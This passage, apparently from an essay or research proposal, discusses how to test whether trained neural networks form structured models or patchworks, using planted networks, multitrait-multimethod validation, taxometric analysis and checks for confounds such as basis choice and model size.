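The tripled table and the tripled carrying machine look the same when the tester disturbs only one part. The tester can instead increase the damage until, say, 10% of the answers are wrong, and then compare the patterns of errors, which doesn't require knowing where the copies are. The test of partial repair also has to start from damage that causes wrong answers, because otherwise there would be no errors to fix.

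Spare copies may also slow learning. If a strict majority vote decides the answer, a small change to one copy doesn't alter that answer, so gradient descent gets no signal that the change was in the right direction.

The tripled table is a useful check on any measure of reuse, because it can send every sum through one voter, which contains no arithmetic, like the cable between the plain table and its printer. A crude measure would count the voter as a shared part and score the tripled table as structured. A better measure would count a part only if replacing its value with one from another sum changes the answer in the way the rule predicts.

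A measure passes calibration if it separates patchworks from structured networks both with and without spare copies, and if adding copies barely changes its score. The extrapolation test has some independent support from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which translated small trained transformers into programs and often found a short, simple program in those that could handle longer inputs than those they were trained on.

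The butterfly networks that Sheppard and colleagues trained with and without an organizer would be a good next trial, because nobody deliberately built a mechanism into them.

### Do the measures agree?

The tester can now take the measures that passed and use them on ordinary trained networks. If they all measure the same property, they should rank the networks in broadly the same order. But the rankings could also match for a bad reason, such as the measures sharing a method.

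Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to distinguish the property being measured from the effects of the measurement method. The researcher measures at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations. Measures of the same property by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different properties, even those made by the same method. The properties should also be related in a similar way across methods.

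One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy itself.

The word-association test also had a low reliability, 0.28. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, warn that raw correlations mix real disagreement with measurement error. If repeated runs of each measure correlate at only 0.5, two measures of the same property will also correlate at about 0.5. They correct for this by using several indicators of each property, and they add formal statistical tests of the criteria. For networks, the tester could repeat each measure with different random damage.

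The example below measures two properties, structure and redundancy, using two methods, removing parts and changing weights. The tester measures structure by how orderly the errors are, and redundancy by how many answers survive. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 10, and **all of them are invented**.

| Network | Order, parts removed | Order, weights changed | Survival, parts removed | Survival, weights changed |
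|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| F | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two measures of order correlate at 0.9, as do the two measures of survival. Order and survival correlate at 0.1 when measured by the same method and at 0 when measured by different methods. The two methods therefore give consistent measurements of structure and distinguish it from redundancy. If the two measures of order had correlated at 0.1, and order and survival at 0.9 under the same method, the result would have resembled the schoolchildren's ratings.

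### Two groups or a continuous range?

In the invented data, four networks have low scores for order and four have high ones. Real scores would rarely separate so clearly. If two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, a chart of all the scores shows two humps only when the group averages are more than two standard deviations apart, and otherwise shows one.

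A measure can also make groups appear where none exist. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could carry a network's answer more than 90% of the time. In one network, the size of that set dropped from four to three between two stages of training, although accuracy was at or near 100% at both. A set of three units had merely crossed the 90% threshold. The success rate is a safer measure than the number of units because it can change gradually.

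Psychologists have the same problem when they ask whether depressed people form a separate group or are at one end of a range that includes everyone. Meehl (1995), in *Bootstraps taxometrics*, insisted that such questions are empirical and "not a matter of convention or preference". His taxometric methods check the relations between measures for patterns that two hidden groups would produce.

In *Taxometrics*, Ruscio (2015) illustrates one of these methods with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues. Very tall people are mostly men, so pitch and sensitivity should be only weakly related among them. People of medium height include many men and many women, who differ on average in both traits, so the two should be more strongly related among them. A relation that is strongest in the middle of the height range is a sign of two groups.

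*Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) describes another method, which sorts the cases by one measure, cuts the list in various places, and compares the averages of a second measure above and below each cut. We can sort the invented networks by their order after parts are removed, and use their order after weights are changed as the second measure. Cutting after B gives averages of 2 below and 6 above, a difference of 4. The difference is 6 when the cut is after D and 4 when it is after F, so it peaks at the boundary between the groups.

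Now suppose that the second measure had averaged 2 for A and B, 4 for C and D, 6 for E and F, and 8 for G and H. The difference would then be 4 at all three cuts, with no peak. (With bell-shaped scores on a continuous range, the curve would typically sag in the middle.)

Eight networks are far too few for a real analysis. Ruscio and Wang recommend at least 300 cases, with at least 50 in the smaller group, and measures on which the groups differ by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Within each group, the measures should correlate only weakly with each other. This condition could be hard to meet, because better-trained networks may score higher on every measure.

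### False groups

Taxometric methods have a history of finding groups too easily. Researchers used to judge the curves by eye, but now they usually simulate data with the same sample size, distributions and correlations as the real data, once with two groups and once with a continuous range. An index from 0 to 1 then shows which simulation's curve the real one resembles more. Values above 0.55 favour two groups, values below 0.45 favour a continuous range, and values in between are ambiguous.

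In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues compared 502 findings from this kind of research. Of the findings made without the index, 57.8% favoured separate groups, compared with 16.7% of those made with it. The difference was especially large for schizotypy, which Meehl developed the method to study and which is a set of personality traits linked to schizophrenia. Researchers found a separate group in 29 of 33 analyses without the index, but in one of 11 with it.

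The choice of cases can also create groups in the data. A sample of 150 hospital patients and 150 healthy students may show two groups only because it leaves out everyone in between. Mixing tiny arithmetic networks with large language models could produce two groups in the same way. Two clusters among the planted networks would also be meaningless, because the networks' builder put them there.

A better sample would be networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, like the 278 that Yang and Park trained on city questions. Such networks can still work differently inside. In ten training runs of one language model, He and colleagues found that similarly accurate networks used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task.

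Planted networks can still help check the measures. One can change the plain table into the carrying machine row by row and apply a measure at evenly spaced steps. If the measure finds two groups among those steps, the measure itself has created the split.

The tester should fix the decision rule before collecting any scores:

| Result in ordinary trained networks | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The calibrated measures disagree by more than measurement error explains | "Structure" is several properties |
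| They agree, and the index is below 0.45 | There is a scale |
| They agree, and the index is above 0.55 | There is a line |
| They agree, and the index is between 0.45 and 0.55 | No conclusion yet |

One sample could still mislead, so the result should hold for several tasks and kinds of network. The index also tests only whether networks form two groups or a continuous range, so it could miss three or more groups.

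### What could spoil the result

The tester's choice of domain and tasks can decide the result. The calculator that carries when it adds but looks up its products would seem structured if tested on addition and a patchwork if tested on multiplication. The best protection is to publish the task list in advance, report a separate score for each domain, and have a second team repeat the test with its own tasks. The tester also has to decide beforehand which readouts to allow, as Li and colleagues require for a world model.

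Some measures depend on the basis, the set of directions used to describe a network's activations. For example, one network might hold a carry c in one unit and a digit sum t in another. A second network could hold c + t and c − t instead, and its next layer could recover c and t by adding or subtracting them and halving the result. Both networks would give the same answers, but removing one unit would damage one quantity in the first network and both in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses such changes in simple linear networks. The changes leave the outputs the same but affect what a linear readout can decode, how similar two networks appear, and how sensitive they are to noise. The tester should therefore repeat the measures in more than one basis and distrust any result that appears in only one.

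Size and skill could also make unrelated measures agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They found that benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. One benchmark for social bias ranked them more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In some cases, sharing a format made benchmarks agree more than sharing a subject did. A test of structure should therefore compare networks of similar size and accuracy, or measure size and accuracy separately and check that structure is not just a combination of the two.

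Closed models are the hardest to test because outsiders can't inspect their internals. Researchers built two small networks, one with internal loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs were identical at the moment of response, so no number of tests that set the input and read the output at that moment could tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

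For a closed model, outsiders can test extrapolation and, if the company offers fine-tuning, how the model learns a new task. Neither test is enough, since the training data might already include the "new" cases and fine-tuning can damage what the model has already learned. The developer, or an evaluator with full access, would have to make the other measurements.

### What would count against each side?

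Some studies have compared several of these measures on the same networks. Yang and Park related the quality of a network's internal map to how well it generalised after fine-tuning, and Vafa and colleagues compared their inductive bias scores with performance on new Othello tasks. Do and colleagues measured both curvature and how neatly the units divided the work. *Not all solutions are created equal* comes close to the proposed design because it keeps the outputs fixed, but its networks lack the non-linear steps that most trained networks depend on. None of the four studies covers the whole set of measures or varies redundancy separately.

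If ordinary networks scored close to the planted carrying machines in most domains, that would be evidence against Freeborn's hypothesis that trained networks typically have a fractured understanding. If networks that predicted unseen cases well often scored closer to the planted tables, that would be evidence against the opposite view, that good prediction usually comes with a unified model.

A clear split into two groups would count against the idea that structure is only a matter of degree. A continuous range would better fit Freeborn's view that understanding comes in degrees, with most real systems somewhere between pure memorisation and a compact model. A range would count against sorting networks into two distinct kinds, but the contrast would still be meaningful, just as "tall" and "short" are meaningful without a sharp boundary between them.

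If there is no real difference between the two kinds of system, the measures should disagree, or agree only because they track size, skill or redundancy. The tester can also check whether the structure scores are useful in practice by keeping one kind of unfamiliar input out of the whole procedure, then using the scores to predict which networks will fail on it. If they predict this no better than ordinary accuracy does, they are of little help to someone deciding whether to trust a network.
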